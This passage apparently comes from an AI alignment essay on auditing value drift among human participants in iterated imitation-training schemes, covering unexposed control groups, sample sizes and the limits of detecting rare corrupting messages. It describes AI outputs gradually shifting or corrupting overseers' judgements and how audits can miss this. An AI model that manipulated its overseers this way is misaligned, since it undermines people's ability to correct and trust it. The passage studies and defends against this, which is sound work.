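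Engineers could also use unexposed people only for the small questions. In the imitated group of seven, four members work without help, and an unexposed person can do their job well, for instance by estimating how much food one country wastes. Engineers would have to assign such questions on purpose. *Just Imitate Humans?* notes that if the real person always manages the models, the models get no further training on subtasks, such as making a good spreadsheet for a manager. This arrangement would protect a large part of the tree, but H would still be exposed at the top, where H combines the answers and makes the value judgements.

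### Judges, a share of the data, or auditors

If unexposed people can't supply all the training data, they could still choose between reports that exposed participants had written with M2. But they would have to read the reports, so anyone who did this for long would become exposed. They would also be as easy to sway as any other reader who doesn't know the subject.

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a way to test an oracle's answers to questions with no obvious right answer. If the oracle chose a research project, they would fund that project and another picked at random, then have people compare the results. Climate judges could compare two pilot schemes in the same way without reading M2's case for either, but they would have to wait for the pilots to finish.

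Unexposed people could instead supply a fixed share of the training data. This limits how far inherited errors can build up, but it also pulls the next model back towards what people produce without AI help.

Unexposed people could instead act as auditors. Engineers would compare their answers with those of exposed people and never use them for training. This takes fewer people and less work from each. In a scheme that collects 100,000 reports a round, a 20% share means 20,000 unaided reports, whereas an audit can use short questions and, to detect a moderate shift, about 1,560 unexposed people. An audit corrects nothing by itself, and if engineers keep adjusting the scheme until the audit shows no shift, they are in effect training on it. Even so, auditing seems the best first use of unexposed people, who will be scarce, because without an audit engineers won't know whether they need the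 other two uses.

Holding back some data isn't a substitute for keeping some participants unexposed. Engineers routinely hold back some human ratings and test whether the trained model agrees with them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which concerns raters working under sustained strain, points out that this test can't reveal a bias if the held-back ratings come from the same affected people. Likewise, a model that has learned H's acquired taste for spraying will agree very well with H's other reports.

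### Designing a drift audit

A workable audit might go as follows:

1. Before round one, engineers write a set of short questions that a person can answer without help. Some have answers that engineers know or will soon learn, such as next season's rainfall. Others ask for value judgements, such as whether spraying deserves more than 5% of the budget.
2. In each round, they recruit new people and assign them at random to two groups.
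3. For a month, one group works with the current model and the other does the same work without it.
4. Both groups then answer the questions alone, and engineers compare the results.

Random assignment matters because the people who stay in a scheme may differ from those who leave. If engineers compared long-serving participants with outsiders, any difference they found might only reflect who enjoys working with AI, rather than the influence of its outputs.

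Differences between individual raters can hide a trend. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), human reviewers scored recordings of an AI agent in fortnightly batches. The fortnight explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%. The paper recommends giving part of every batch to two reviewers and keeping at least one reviewer on every batch, so that a change of reviewers doesn't look like a change in the agent. An audit with fresh recruits lacks that continuity, so it relies on large random groups, in which individual differences mostly average out.

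Some questions should stay the same from round to round so that engineers can detect shifts in participants' standards. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), raters scored AI-generated research ideas in two waves, and the second wave's ideas scored 0.29 points higher. But the raters also scored an unchanged idea written by people 0.44 points higher the second time. After adjustment for that drift, the AI's ideas had changed by −0.16 points, with a plausible range from −0.77 to 0.45, so there was no sign of improvement. Repeating a question doesn't show why standards moved, so engineers still need the two groups to tell whether working with the model was the cause.

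### How many people it takes

Suppose half of the unexposed group would give spraying more than 5% of the budget, and each person answers one question. The table shows how many people each group needs for a two-sided test to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no shift.

| Exposed group's rate | Shift | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 points | about 385 |
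| 55% | 5 points | about 1,560 |
| 52% | 2 points | about 9,800 |
| 51% | 1 point | about 39,000 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes roughly four times as many people. Fewer people are needed if each answers more questions, but the reduction is less than proportional because a person who favours spraying on one question tends to favour it on others. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.1, asking each person twenty questions would cut the number needed from 1,560 to about 230. With that many people, researchers could measure the average lean across the twenty questions but not the shift on any one of them.

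A drift of one point per round would go unnoticed at first. By round five it might reach five points, which an audit of 1,560 per group would probably detect if engineers compared exposed people with unexposed ones. If they compared each round's exposed group only with the previous round's, they would have only a one-point change to detect each time.

Testing fresh recruits also measures only how a month with M5 affects a newcomer, whereas H has worked through five rounds. To measure the effect on H, engineers would have to assign people to groups at the start of the project and keep one group away from the models until the project ended, which would be expensive and hard to enforce.

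A difference between the groups doesn't prove damage, either. The exposed group may rank food waste higher because the model gave them a better figure. Engineers can check which group is more accurate on questions with known answers. On value judgements they learn only that the groups differ, and must then review how the exposed group came to its view, as Christiano's test requires.

### Why an audit can miss rare corruption

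The audit detects small changes in many people, but a message that turns one participant in ten thousand against the project would hardly change the average.

If engineers test for such failures directly and find none in 3,000 trials, they can rule out rates above about 0.1% with 95% confidence, because at 0.1% they would have had only about a 5% chance of seeing none. But the rate could still be slightly below 0.1%, which would mean nearly a thousand failures per round in a scheme with a million decisions per round. To rule out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence, they would need about three million trials without a failure.

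The trials also have to resemble the dangerous cases. A corrupting message might appear only when an attacker plants one, or only in long conversations about one subject, and ordinary audit questions may never recreate those conditions. Christiano guesses that people who set out to find such messages are 10 to 1,000 times as effective as chance. If so, 3,000 deliberate attempts would be equivalent to between 30,000 and three million random ones.

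### Who does this now

Many experiments on AI advice include an unaided group, but they usually last one session. *EduPanel* (2026), a test of an AI system that scores teaching videos, got a reference free of AI influence from the same people who later saw the AI's output. Twelve experts from universities in Taiwan rated 12 videos blind, then rated them again after seeing the AI's scores and reasons, some of which the researchers had replaced with deliberate errors. For the reference, the researchers dropped the highest and lowest blind ratings for each item and averaged the rest.

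This takes few resources, and an iterated scheme could do the same in round one. But the experts were unexposed only in the first sitting. By the second round of a real scheme, they would already have worked with the AI before giving their blind ratings. None of the studies discussed so far kept a group unexposed while engineers trained one model after another on other people's answers. An AI company may do this without publishing it.

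### Finding people who are still unexposed

Some people won't agree to go without AI. In early 2026, researchers measuring how much AI speeds up software developers reported that significantly more developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without it. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who joined. They thought losing these developers probably made the measured speed-up too small. An audit would have the same problem if the people who depend most on AI refused to risk a month without it, because the remaining participants would be the ones AI changes least.

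Others will agree and then use a chatbot anyway, as some crowd workers already do. If 30% of the unexposed group secretly worked with the scheme's model, a true shift of 5 points would appear as a shift of 3.5 points, and engineers would need about 3,200 people per group to detect it.

Even honest recruits read the web, where many newer pages show signs of being written by AI. Engineers could look for people who avoid AI entirely, but those people are probably unusual in other ways, including in their views on technical fixes such as spraying.

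Random assignment doesn't solve this, because it measures only the effect of extra exposure. Suppose 50% of people would have favoured more money for spraying before chatbots existed, everyday AI text has since moved everyone to 54%, and a month with M5 moves people to 55%. The audit would have to detect a one-point difference, which takes about 39,000 people per group, even though the exposed group has moved five points in total. *Reliability of AI Agents* has a milder version of the problem, since a drift shared by its reviewers would look exactly like a change in the agent.

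Engineers could record answers to a large set of questions now, while relatively unexposed people are easier to find, and compare later groups' answers with them. The recorded answers would stay free of later influence, but they would become dated and couldn't cover questions nobody had thought to ask, such as how to respond if a spraying programme that began in 2031 failed to cool the planet.
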